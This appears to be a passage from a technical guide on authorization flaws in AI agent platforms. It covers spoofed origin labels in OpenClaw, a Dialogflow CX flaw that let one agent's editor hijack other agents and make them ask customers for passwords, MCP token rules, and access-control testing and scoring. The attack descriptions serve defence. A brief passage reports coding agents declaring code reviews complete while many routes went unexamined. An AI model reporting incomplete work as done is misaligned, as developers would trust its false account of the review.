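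The platform has to write the origin label itself, or a caller may forge it. OpenClaw reserved some origin fields in `chat.send` for its bridge to outside coding agents, but recognised the bridge by details that each client supplied about itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gateway chat.send ACP-only provenance guard could be bypassed by client identity spoofing* (2026) explains that any authenticated operator client could imitate the bridge and fill in those fields. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.28.

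### When one edit permission reaches other agents

Separate permissions for each agent are useful only if the agents are isolated from each other in practice. In Dialogflow CX, an administrator can restrict a developer to one agent in a project. But in July 2026, the security company Varonis reported a flaw that let someone with permission to edit one agent take over others in the same project.

A Dialogflow playbook contains an agent's instructions and can include code blocks, which the developer writes in Python. Anyone with permission to edit a playbook (`dialogflow.playbooks.update`) could therefore run code. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that Google ran the code blocks of all a project's agents in one shared environment, where one agent's code could change files that the others depended on. An attacker could read the other agents' conversations and make those agents ask customers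 for passwords. Agents without code blocks were not affected.

Google's permission check correctly allowed the developer to edit that agent, but the edit had effects beyond the agent. Google Cloud's *Code blocks* states that code blocks can't store lasting data or make remote calls directly, but Varonis found that code in these blocks could change files and connect to the internet. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have underestimated what a developer with edit permission could do.

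The attacker needed edit access first, so The Hacker News (2026) considers a malicious insider or a stolen developer account the realistic threat. The flaw is therefore less urgent than one that exposes a server to strangers, but restricting developers to one agent is meant to limit this kind of attacker.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the fix in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google says that it has fully mitigated the problem, that it knows of no affected customers, and that customers don't need to do anything. Varonis also knows of no attacks before the fix, but says that it and Google recommend reviewing past playbook changes. Such a review may not show whether anyone used the flaw, because Google's logs didn't record changes to the shared files.

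An earlier Dialogflow flaw, CVE-2025-12952, is a clearer case of a confused deputy. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-50307 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2025) explains that a developer who could edit an agent's webhooks could make them use one of Dialogflow's own access tokens, and so gain access to the whole project. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes* record that in June 2025 Google stopped letting webhooks and tools use these tokens. Most customers can instead use service accounts, which are program identities with permissions the customer chooses.

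The release notes also describe a missing authorization check in playbook imports, which Google fixed in March 2026. As with Paperclip's company import, an imported file could give a user more power than their role allowed. Here, that may have included control of the project.

### Carrying the caller's identity to tools

An agent's tools often run on other servers, which need their own evidence of who is making a request. For tools connected through MCP, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules for how a client, such as an agent, can use a protected server on a person's behalf. These rules, from the protocol version dated 28 July 2026, cover only HTTP connections, not local tool servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output. Authorization is optional in MCP.

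Each token has an audience, the server that should accept it. The client must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must refuse tokens issued for any other. A malicious calendar server therefore can't reuse a token it receives to access the company's file server. Model Context Protocol notes that this protection depends partly on whether the authorization server, which issues the tokens, can bind them to an audience. The July version clarifies that a client must not reuse its own credentials with a different authorization server.

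The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards it to another API. According to an earlier MCP draft, this can bypass request limits and monitoring that depend on the token's audience. A server that needs to call another API should obtain a separate token for that API.

None of this lets the calendar server identify who messaged the agent. If Maya authorized the agent, it presents her token whether she or Ben made the request. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, which the security vendor Tigera wrote while the July version was still a release candidate, lists delegation and authorizing individual requests among the matters MCP leaves to others. The agent platform therefore has to apply the intersection rule before it calls the tool, or get a token that represents Ben.

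OAuth token exchange, a standard published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way to get such a token. If Ben has signed in to the agent platform with his company account, it can work like this:

1. The platform sends the authorization server Ben's token and another that identifies the agent.
2. It names the tool server and requests only the scopes the task needs, such as `invoices.read`.
3. The authorization server decides whether this agent may act for Ben, and with which scopes.
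4. It issues a new token for the tool server, naming Ben as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The tool server checks the token and applies its own rules.

The standard also allows a token that names only Ben, but then the tool server can't distinguish his own requests from the agent's. If the token names both Ben and the agent, the server can keep better logs and restrict the agent separately.

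The company has to configure its authorization server to limit the new token to scopes that both the caller and the agent have, because RFC 8693 doesn't require this. If a request passes through several agents, the token can list the earlier ones, but the standard requires servers to consider only the subject and the current actor when they decide on access. Each exchange therefore has to narrow the scopes, or the earlier agents' limits will be lost.

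Token exchange works best within one company, where the tool servers can trust the same authorization server. For an outside service such as GitHub, Ben usually has to authorize the agent there himself. Token exchange also requires his first token to come from a real sign-in. If a platform identified him by an email address in the request, as ServiceNow's chatbot did, the exchange could produce a valid token for an impostor.

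### Scheduled agents

When an agent runs unattended overnight, no caller is present to supply permissions. Giving the run the owner's full authority is a tempting way to keep it from failing.

OpenClaw's hooks let other programs use a special token to start an agent. Because of a flaw that OSV lists as CVE-2026-53814, some of these runs received the owner's authority over MCP tools instead of permissions suited to a hook. According to Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-53814*, someone with a hook token could then make lasting changes to scheduled jobs. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.20.

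A safer approach is to save the identity of the person who created the job, together with J, the permissions the job needs. When the job runs, the platform calculates:

P = J ∩ C ∩ A

The platform should check the creator's and the agent's current permissions each time a scheduled job runs. Suppose Ben schedules a weekly email summary of new invoices, which requires `invoices.read` and `mail.send`. If his company later takes away his permission to send email, the job no longer has all the permissions it needs. The platform should then stop the job and tell him, since a partly completed job can cause confusion.

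The job also stops when Ben leaves the company, which may surprise colleagues who rely on it. If a whole team needs the job, it may be better to create a service account with only those two permissions. But anyone who can edit the job's instructions can then use those permissions, much as a playbook editor could use the shared environment in Dialogflow. So only people who hold every permission in J should be able to edit the job, just as OpenClaw lets people approve a device only if they hold every scope it requests.

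Queued work has to keep its limits too. OSV describes a flaw in which OpenClaw recovered queued deliveries without their group conversation's tool restrictions. It affected versions from 2026.4.10 until the fix in 2026.4.14.

A long job may need another permission partway through. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, the July version of MCP clarifies how clients request extra access and use refresh tokens during such jobs. If nobody is available to approve the request, the job should pause until someone is. Giving each job its own refresh token lets the owner revoke one job's access without interrupting the others.

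Some vendors are moving towards access that lasts only as long as a task. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that Microsoft is adding controls that grant agents access per task and tighten it as their assessed risk rises. Per-task access suits scheduled jobs because their owners usually know in advance what each run will need.

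## Testing every route before release and after a fix

Even a platform with good rules for callers, credentials and agents can leave a route open if a developer forgets to apply them there. Tests can reveal the omission before release, but only if they include requests that the platform should refuse.

### Turning the access matrix into tests

Together, the access matrix and the inventory of routes give a set of requests and the result each should have. Suppose that Alpha and Beta are two companies on the illustrative platform from earlier, and that creating an API key for an agent requires a manager at the company that owns the agent. The tests for one interface would be:

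| Caller | Agent's owner | Expected reply | New keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | Alpha | 401 | 0 |
| Invented or revoked token | Alpha | 401 | 0 |
| Viewer at Alpha | Alpha | 403 | 0 |
| Contributor at Alpha | Alpha | 403 | 0 |
| Manager at Alpha | Beta | 404 | 0 |
| Manager at Alpha | Alpha | 201 | 1 |

The replies are standard HTTP codes. A 401 means the caller isn't authenticated, a 403 means an authenticated caller lacks permission, a 404 means the object doesn't exist, and a 201 means the server created something. The reply for Beta's agent is 404, the same as for an unused ID, so that a caller can't work out which IDs are real by comparing replies.

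The tester then repeats the tests through every other interface that reaches the operation. A chat command returns no HTTP code, so the tester has to check how many new keys were created. That number matters over HTTP too, because a server may return an error and still carry out the request. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) reports nine web application flaws in which a failed check didn't stop the request.

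Missing and invalid credentials need separate tests because a server may check a credential only if the caller sends one. Such a server rejects an invalid token but admits a caller with no token. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) describes a test for this flaw.

Each request that should fail has to be valid in every other respect. If a test leaves out a required field, the server may reject the request for that reason, and the test will pass even though the permission check is missing. The test in the last row of the table guards against this by sending the same kind of request from a caller who should succeed.

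Scopes need a slightly different approach because they don't form a simple ranking. OpenClaw's ten scopes can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, but a tester doesn't need to try them all. The most useful test caller holds every scope except the required one and any broader scope that includes it. If the platform refuses that caller, it should also refuse anyone who holds only some of those scopes.

A program can generate most of these tests from the matrix. The example platform needs one test for each of its 600 access decisions, plus two for each of its 150 routes, one with missing credentials and one with invented ones. If 20 of its 30 operations act on something a company owns, testing each of their five routes with another company's object adds 100 tests. At a tenth of a second each, all 1,000 tests take less than two minutes. Most of the work is writing one valid request for each route and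 setting up two companies with a user at every level.

### Why tests of permitted use miss these flaws

Developers mostly test whether features work, and features still work when an access check is missing. Code coverage doesn't reveal the missing check either, because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run.

A forbidden request may also look identical to a permitted one. Barach (2026) points out in *AuthProbe* that scanners with only one account therefore miss these flaws. The same request for Beta's agent is permitted from a manager at Beta but forbidden from a manager at Alpha, so a test needs at least two accounts and a record of which company owns the agent. AuthProbe, an open-source scanner, reads the routes from an API's machine-readable description and tries them under two or more accounts. On a made-up recruitment API, it found every forbidden read that Barach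 had planted and raised no false alarms on a secure version, though real applications usually have more complicated rules.

Tests can even protect a flaw, as OpenClaw's Telegram test did until the developers reversed its expected result.

### Making the build fail when a route has no permission

Tests generated from an inventory don't cover a route that somebody adds later and forgets to list. The build, which turns source code into a release, can catch this by comparing the server's routes with the table of permissions:

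```
for each route registered in the server:
    fail the build if the table has no entry for it
for each entry in the table:
    fail the build if no such route exists
    run the tests for that entry
```

A route can be marked public, but someone has to write that entry, and a reviewer will see it in the change. The list of routes should come from the server's router, since documentation may be out of date. Plugins aren't present during the build, so the server has to run the same check of routes against entries when it loads a plugin, and refuse any route without an entry.

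OpenClaw's developers test that every core gateway method has a scope. A stricter option is to make the permission a required argument of the function that registers a route, so that in a typed language the program won't compile if a route lacks one.

Neither method shows that the server enforces the permission or that the developer chose the right one. For instance, the routes of PraisonAI's older API server had an authentication check, but it was switched off. The build therefore has to run the tests as well as check the table.

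### AgentOS stayed open after its fix

PraisonAI's AgentOS component makes agents available through a web API. CVE-2026-40151 let strangers read the agents' instructions through that API, and the advisory listed version 4.5.128 as fixed. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3507* (2026), which reproduces the later advisory GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24, that version was still vulnerable, as were the later versions the reporter tested, up to 4.6.57.

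In all of them, a caller without a credential could list the agents and send them messages. A wrong token also worked, because the routes never checked it. GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026) is dated 18 June and lists 4.6.59 as the fixed version.

The test without a credential would have caught this on either route. Repeating the original report's request on version 4.5.128 would also have shown that it still worked, so the developers didn't need a new test.

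The reporter's method is worth copying. To avoid paying for a real model, the reporter used a stand-in agent that wrote a line to a file whenever it received a message, which proved that the requests reached the agent. For comparison, the reporter sent similar requests to another PraisonAI API server. That server refused requests with a missing or wrong token and accepted those with the correct one, so the test could evidently recognise a working check.

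The original advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2919*, recommended an optional API key, with authentication on by default once the owner configures a key. With that fix, the server would still accept unauthenticated requests if no key were set. The later advisory suggests a regression test to check that the server refuses to start when it is set to listen beyond loopback with no authentication configured.

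Tests also have to check for the exact reply expected. In the code at the time, importing AgentOS by one of its names caused an error, while another name led to the same open server. A test that used the first name and counted any error as a refusal would have passed, even though the server was still open.

An advisory had listed PraisonAI's A2U event stream as fixed in version 4.5.115, but GitLab's *GHSA-jxcw-qp4h-6jfq* (2026) reports that the documented start command still exposed it without authentication. A test that built the server in code and gave it a token could have missed this, so testers should also start the server with the documented command. GitLab's *GHSA-9752-mhqh-h34f* (2026) describes open AgentOS routes in PraisonAI's separate TypeScript package, which needs its own tests because a fix to the Python code doesn't change it.

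### Paperclip fixed one route and missed its neighbours

After Paperclip fixed the import route in CVE-2026-41679, the routes for agents' API keys still had the same kind of mistake. They checked for board access but not for access to the company that owned the agent. GitHub's *GHSA-47WQ-CJ9Q-WPMP* (2026) explains that a newly registered user who belonged to no company could create a key for any agent whose ID they knew. Paperclip tied the new key to the agent's company, so it passed every later company check.

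The correct check was 12 lines below in the same file, on the route for waking an agent. According to the advisory, the gap was missed because the import fix "did not audit sibling routes". Routes for pausing, resuming, terminating and deleting agents had the same gap.

A second advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-3XX2-MQJM-HG9X* (2026), covers the same three key routes. It adds that an earlier change had fixed several other routes and added regression tests for them, but left these three unchanged. Both advisories appeared on 16 April and list 2026.416.0 as the fixed version.

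Only the test with another company's object would have caught this flaw, because Paperclip already rejected callers without a credential and the attacker had the board access that the routes required.

The route for revoking a key needs one more test. It took an agent's ID and a key's ID but used only the key's, so a caller could revoke any key whose ID they knew. If a developer fixed this by checking only the caller's access to the agent, the route would refuse a manager at Alpha who sent the IDs of Beta's agent and Beta's key, and a test of that request would pass. But the manager could still revoke Beta's key by sending its ID with that of one of Alpha's agents. Whenever a request contains two IDs, the tester should try one the caller may use with one they may not.

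GitHub also suggests searching the code for every board check that no company or administrator check follows. If this search had run as a build rule, it would have flagged the key routes and neighbouring routes. It would also flag some routes where board access is enough, such as one that lists the caller's own companies, so developers would need a way to mark exceptions. The search can't find a route with no board check, which is one reason to combine it with the table of permissions. The second advisory recommends also putting the company check in the code that creates, lists and revokes keys.

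For any repair, a developer can work in this order:

1. Write a test for the reported request and confirm that it fails on the old version.
2. Run the same test on every route that handles the same kind of object or relies on the same check.
3. Fix all the routes that fail.
4. Build the release package, start it with the documented command and run all the tests again.
5. Only then list that version as fixed.

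Paperclip's remaining gaps would have appeared at the second step and AgentOS's at the fourth.

### What automated search finds in MCP servers

Researchers have also built tools that look for flaws without needing a list of expected results. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran 273 open-source MCP servers and found 253 vulnerabilities in 118 of them.

Their program reads a tool's description to work out what each input should be, such as a file path inside a certain folder. It then fuzzes the tool by sending it many automatically generated inputs, and looks for any that the tool accepts but shouldn't. This produced 508 candidates. The researchers rejected 103 of them, about a fifth, as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates.

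Almost all the vulnerabilities concern hostile input. In 115 cases a tool returned that input unchanged, in 64 it followed a path outside the permitted folder, and in 58 it let a caller insert text into its logs. No category covers missing authorization checks, because the program doesn't compare what different callers may do. The figure of 118 servers therefore doesn't show how many MCP servers lack authorization. The sample also favours servers that run without outside accounts, and permissions often matter most on servers that need such accounts.

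Four of the servers affected the researchers' computer during the tests. One deleted files outside its folder, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't started. Permission tests carry the same risk, because a request that should fail may succeed and delete something. They belong on a disposable installation with no real data.

A program can test for missing authentication by trying to connect without a credential, which makes it easier to measure than missing authorization. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication. Some of these may offer only public information.

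Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for authorization in the code of 6,137 MCP servers. Their tool traces each call to any sensitive operation it can reach, such as running a command, and looks for a check of the caller on the way. Where the code alone doesn't settle the matter, it runs the server and tries the call. It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. On a sample of 100 projects, its detection of authorization had a recall of 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. (Recall is the share of real cases that a tool finds.)

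### How well tools detect missing authorization

Yang and colleagues collected 69 pairs of routes from public fixes, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. A good tool flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. They compared their own tool, FLINT, with several others:

| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (excluding Go code) | 0% | 0% |
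| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Language model given the route's code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% |

CodeQL and Semgrep are static analysers, which search code for predefined patterns. Semgrep flagged repaired code almost as often as vulnerable code, so its warnings are weak evidence of whether a route is safe. Claude Code and Codex CLI are coding agents that can explore a whole project. Here they ran on the same inexpensive DeepSeek model as FLINT, so they may perform better with a stronger one.

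In FLINT, a language model lists the data that a route touches and the checks that protect it. Ordinary code then tests whether each check restricts the caller's access to the particular object. This helps catch checks that look right but don't restrict access. In one application, a route for deleting access tokens checked whether the caller could delete a token with a certain owner, but it used the caller's own ID as the owner's ID instead of reading the owner's ID from the stored token, so every caller passed. A language model that was shown the code accepted the check as a defence, but FLINT rejected it.

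FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack on their own copy of the application. In 41 cases the application checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. A reviewer who only confirms that every route has a check would miss many of these flaws. A test that tries to access another user's object would catch most of them, because its result doesn't depend on how the check is written.

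The coding agents' results seem to conflict with those in *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026). *ABSENTIA* assembled 30 published access control flaws from 25 applications and tested a plain agent, CodeQL and Semgrep on them. The agent found 3. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings.

Most of the difference probably comes from the task. Yang and colleagues told the agents which route to examine, while Duarte and colleagues gave theirs a whole application, with a median of 220 routes. The agent could take 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it ended the review as complete. When the researchers listed the routes first and gave them to the same model one at a time, it found 18 of the 30 flaws. Listing the routes first evidently helps automated reviewers as much as human ones.

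The full ABSENTIA method also prompts the model to write what each route should guarantee and then describe a request that would break that guarantee. It found 19 flaws and correctly stopped reporting 17 of them once the developers had fixed them. It averaged 77 reports per application. A second language model confirmed about half of the reports it checked, and a security researcher confirmed 42% of a smaller sample, so a team would have to read roughly two reports for each real problem.

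Such a tool can miss flaws, so a clean result doesn't prove that an application is safe. When the researchers ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the known flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%. The median run costs $44, but a run can cost over $300. After a change to the code, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdicts on unaffected routes, a median of 37% of them, which makes regular use cheaper. It suits a review before each major release, while the tests from the matrix can run on every change.

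Fuzzing has had mixed results. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 PHP web applications. The fuzzer found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones, with few false alarms. It monitors the application's database queries, so it can detect a forbidden change even if the reply looks normal.

Sahin and colleagues extended EvoMaster, a fuzzer for web APIs, to look for missing authorization using only the server's replies. For example, if a user can't delete an item but can overwrite it, a check is probably missing. The method found the flaws they had planted in small examples but no missing authorization check in eight deliberately vulnerable APIs or in 36 others. An earlier experiment had found such a flaw in one of the eight. The researchers suspect that the fuzzer sometimes changed the passwords of its own test accounts and could no longer sign in. A tester can avoid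 this by restoring the accounts after each test.

### A tool has to know the intended policy

All these tools need information about who should have access before they can identify a missing check as a flaw. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a route that returns any invoice to any signed-in user. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if the company shares its invoices, and the route's code may be identical in both cases. By contrast, a tool can detect input that alters a database query without any information about the business.

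Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to every server, that it must check the caller on every sensitive call. That makes sense for a shared server, but someone who runs a server on a laptop for a single agent may want it to remember an earlier login. Some of the 46.4% of servers that break the rule may therefore be safe in the way their owners use them.

EvoMaster infers the rules from inconsistent replies, so it can't detect a check that is missing from every route. All three of Paperclip's key routes had the same gap, and AgentOS didn't refuse any caller. Comparing a route with its neighbours works better in Paperclip's case, because the wake-up route had the right check. FLINT used this kind of comparison to find a flaw in a Mattermost plugin, which required callers to own a comment to delete or edit it, but not to restore it after deletion.

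A language model can infer a likely policy from names, comments and the structure of the data, but it will sometimes guess wrong, especially about deliberate exceptions. On five whole applications, FLINT raised at least one definite warning for 49% of the routes. Yang and colleagues read all 24 warnings in its strongest category and judged 8 real or plausible, 7 minor and 9 mistaken. Five of the mistaken warnings were about access that the developers had intended.

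The access matrix supplies the missing policy, so a team with one can settle many of these reports by looking up the rule. But tests generated from the matrix repeat its mistakes, such as a rule that lets anyone with board access import a company. So someone who knows what the platform is for and didn't write the code should read the matrix before anyone generates tests from it.

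## Classifying, scoring and acting on a vulnerability report

Tests miss some flaws, and developers often learn about them from outside researchers. The report then has to reach the people who run the platform, in a form that lets them judge how urgent the flaw is. Several organisations may number, label and score the flaw along the way, and they don't always agree.

### From a private report to a public record

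OpenClaw asks researchers to report flaws by email and to publish nothing until there is a fix. The developers try to reproduce the problem and decide whether to accept it as a vulnerability. If they do, they normally release a fix and publish an advisory on GitHub, which gives it a GHSA number. GitHub's staff can then review the advisory, and only a reviewed advisory triggers automatic alerts to projects that use the affected package.

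The CVE programme authorises organisations called numbering authorities to assign CVE numbers. GitHub and the security company VulnCheck are both numbering authorities.

| Part of the record | Who usually decides | Who else may add a version |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory and GHSA number | The project's developers, on GitHub | GitHub, working from a CVE record |
| CVE number | A numbering authority | Nobody |
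| CWE label | Whoever writes the advisory or CVE record | GitHub's reviewers, or NIST, which runs NVD |
| CVSS score | Whoever writes the advisory or CVE record | GitHub's reviewers or NIST |

CISA sometimes adds its own assessment to a vulnerability record. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw that let a device regain a revoked role. VulnCheck assigned its CVE number, and CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give total control.

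An advisory doesn't automatically get a CVE number. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, describes a dispute over this in early 2026, when OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks. VulnCheck asked other numbering authorities to let it assign CVE numbers to 170 advisories that had none. An OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub Security Advisories (GHSAs) were "fine at this stage". MITRE, which oversees many of the numbering authorities, objected that the procedure was for claiming a particular vulnerability, not everything from one project. VulnCheck withdrew the request and has since assigned numbers to OpenClaw flaws individually.

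A CVE number matters because many companies' scanners and patching systems look up flaws only by that number. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, responded that a documented, accessible GHSA should be enough. That is reasonable for someone who runs one agent platform and can follow its advisories on GitHub, but a company with thousands of packages depends on its scanner. GitHub's alerts also have gaps. Gooding cites a study of more than 288,000 advisories in GitHub's database, of which GitHub had reviewed only about 8%.

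Some flaws are fixed without a public advisory. In May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 97 flaws that open-source projects had fixed after Anthropic reported them, of which 88 had a CVE or GHSA number. An owner who upgrades only when an advisory appears would have missed the other nine fixes.

### Choosing a CWE label

A CWE label names the type of mistake behind a flaw. Developers can use it to find similar flaws in their own code, and researchers use it to count flaws of that type. The ten labels below cover most of the access control failures in agent platforms. The examples are flaws that fit each question, but their official labels may differ.

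| Label and name | Question that separates it from its nearest rival | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-306, missing authentication | Does the route ask for no proof of identity at all? If it asks but accepts bad proof, consider 287. | Network-AI's open MCP endpoint |
| CWE-287, improper authentication | Does the route check identity wrongly, in a way no narrower label describes? | LiteLLM admitting callers whose token had failed |
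| CWE-288, bypass by an alternate path | Is the usual route protected while another one isn't? If no route is protected, use 306. | The unprotected routes in PraisonAI's `serve agents` |
| CWE-290, bypass by spoofing | Does the check rely on something the caller can fake? If not, consider 287. | Display names in Nextcloud Talk |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | Is the caller known, but with no check of what they may do? If there is a faulty check, use 863. | OpenClaw's HTTP route for listing models |
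| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | Is there a permission check that gives the wrong answer? | Paperclip's import route, which required only board access |
| CWE-639, bypass through a user-controlled key | Can the caller reach someone else's record by changing an ID? If not, use 862 or 863. | Revoking another company's key in Paperclip |
| CWE-269, improper privilege management | Did the platform assign, track or remove the privileges themselves wrongly? If they were right but an operation ignored them, use 862 or 863. | OpenClaw's token rotation |
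| CWE-1188, insecure default | Did the product ship with an unsafe setting that the owner could have changed? If no setting would help, use 306. | Bifrost's management API |
| CWE-1385, missing origin validation in WebSockets | Can a page from another site connect through the victim's browser? If the attacker connects directly, consider 306. | The gateway flaw that ClawJacked used |

A single flaw can warrant two CWE labels. For example, Bifrost's management API had an unsafe default (CWE-1188) that left it without authentication (CWE-306).

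MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, advises people to choose the most specific entry that the evidence supports. It discourages using CWE-284, "improper access control", which covers nearly everything in the table. It also discourages CWE-287 when a narrower entry fits, and CWE-269 because people often use it to mean "privilege escalation", which describes what an attacker gained rather than the developer's mistake. MITRE permits CWE-862 and CWE-863 but asks people to look for a narrower entry first.

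### One kind of mistake under three labels

OpenClaw's chat-command flaws let a caller with the write scope make changes reserved for administrators. They had nearly the same cause but received different CWE labels. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501* (2026) lists the `/config` flaw as incorrect authorization (CWE-863), and OSV's *CVE-2026-41344* (2026) gives the `/verbose` flaw the same label. OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* labels the flaw in the `send` method CWE-269 (improper privilege management). The `/allowlist` flaw is labeled CWE-269 in OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* and CWE-862 (missing authorization) in OSV's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026).

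Both CWE-862 (missing authorization) and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) are defensible. The `/allowlist` code checked that the sender could use chat commands, so CWE-863 fits the request as a whole, where the check was too weak. CWE-862 fits if one looks only at the code that saved the change, which did not check the caller's scopes. CWE-269 is harder to defend, because the caller's scopes were correct throughout and the command ignored them. A developer searching for earlier cases should look under all three labels, since each returns only part of the series.

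The two `/allowlist` advisories, published seven minutes apart, also appear to describe the same flaw. GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 lists three earlier advisories that it doesn't duplicate, but GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 isn't among them. Only GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 has a CVE number, so counting advisories instead of CVEs gives two flaws rather than one.

GitHub removes some duplicate advisories. OSV's *GHSA-v3c2-39fm-jq4h* (2026) was a second advisory for the `/verbose` flaw, and GitHub withdrew it in favour of the original. Any count of advisories therefore depends partly on its date.

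### How CVSS produces a score

A CVSS score starts from a vector, a short code that describes the flaw. The vector records where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. It also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the harm stays within the vulnerable system, version 3.1 combines these ratings as follows:

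Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A are the three kinds of harm. AV is the attacker's position, AC the difficulty, PR the privileges needed and UI the victim's involvement. Each rating has a fixed value. (A flaw that does no harm scores 0, and no score can exceed 10.)

GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 describes an attacker who connects over the network (0.85), faces no special difficulty (0.77), already has low privileges (0.62) and needs no action from another user (0.85). Harm to integrity is high (0.56), and harm to confidentiality and availability is zero. Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. Their unrounded values add up to 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. This is a medium score, since high scores begin at 7.0.

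VulnCheck's record, OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), rates all of these points the same way but uses CVSS 4.0, which replaces the formula with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons of different vectors. The resulting score is 7.1, so the change of version alone moves the flaw from medium to high. GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 also rates the flaw high but gives no vector, so a reader can't tell why.

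### Why CVE-2026-42429 scores both 2.0 and 6.0

CVE-2026-42429, in which a plugin's code could gain the write scope from a read-only request, shows a real disagreement. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) reproduces GitHub's score, and NVD's *CVE-2026-42429 Detail* (2026) gives VulnCheck's. Both use version 4.0, and their vectors differ on three points:

| | GitHub | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Local | Network |
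| Harm to confidentiality | None | Low |
| Harm to integrity | Low | High |
| Score | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026) had the same vector as GitHub's except that the attacker was on the network, and it scored 2.3. The attacker's position therefore accounts for only 0.3 of the four points, and nearly all the rest comes from the estimate of harm.

VulnCheck's choice of "network" seems better because the flaw affects requests identified by a trusted proxy, which owners usually set up so that people can connect from other computers. The harm is harder to judge because it depends on what the installed plugins do with the write scope. According to GitHub's record, the advisory assumes OpenClaw's trust model, in which all operators trust each other. This may explain its low estimate of the harm, since a trusted person who gains write access is less likely to misuse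 it.

OpenCVE, another vulnerability database, lists a third score for the flaw, 7.1 under CVSS 3.1. This score is high, while the other two are low and medium. Both CVSS 4.0 vectors record separately that the attack works only under certain conditions. CVSS 3.1 includes such conditions in attack complexity, which the vector on OpenCVE rates as low.

Ratings also change over time. The `send` flaw scored 2.3 in April, but by May OSV showed a high rating and a CVSS 3.1 vector with a score of 7.1. The same page still included the developers' assessment, in which they rated the flaw medium and wrote that "high is too high".

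Owners who see conflicting scores should compare the vectors to see which one fits their installation. For CVE-2026-42429, owners who have no trusted proxy or no plugins with HTTP routes can ignore all three scores. Those who give clients read-only access through a proxy should upgrade promptly, even if their scanner shows only the 2.0 score.

### Two studies of OpenClaw's flaws

Labels and scores for individual flaws may be unreliable, but large collections of them can still show where problems concentrate. Two studies have tried this approach on OpenClaw.

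Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories published between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the platform each affected. The gateway's network interface had 121 (25.7%), the chat channels had 119 (25.3%), and the software that filters an agent's commands had 77 (16.4%). The gateway also had the most advisories rated critical or high, with 54.

These shares depend on the date. In the study's February snapshot of 190 advisories, command filters had the largest share, at 24.2%. By April their number had risen from 46 to 77, but their share had fallen because researchers were finding gateway and channel flaws faster. That may reflect a change in where people looked as much as a change in the code. The study also assigns each advisory to only one part, although several of the flaws span more than one, and it doesn't report how often two people would classify an advisory the same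 way.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) classified security reports from users and developers. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out 1,218 that might concern security. They read these and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two people then assigned CWE labels to each report, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed exactly on 95% of the posts and 97% of the issues.

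The 342 reports received 521 labels of 59 types. Access control problems accounted for 184 labels (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4%) and injection (16.7%), in which untrusted input changes what the software does.

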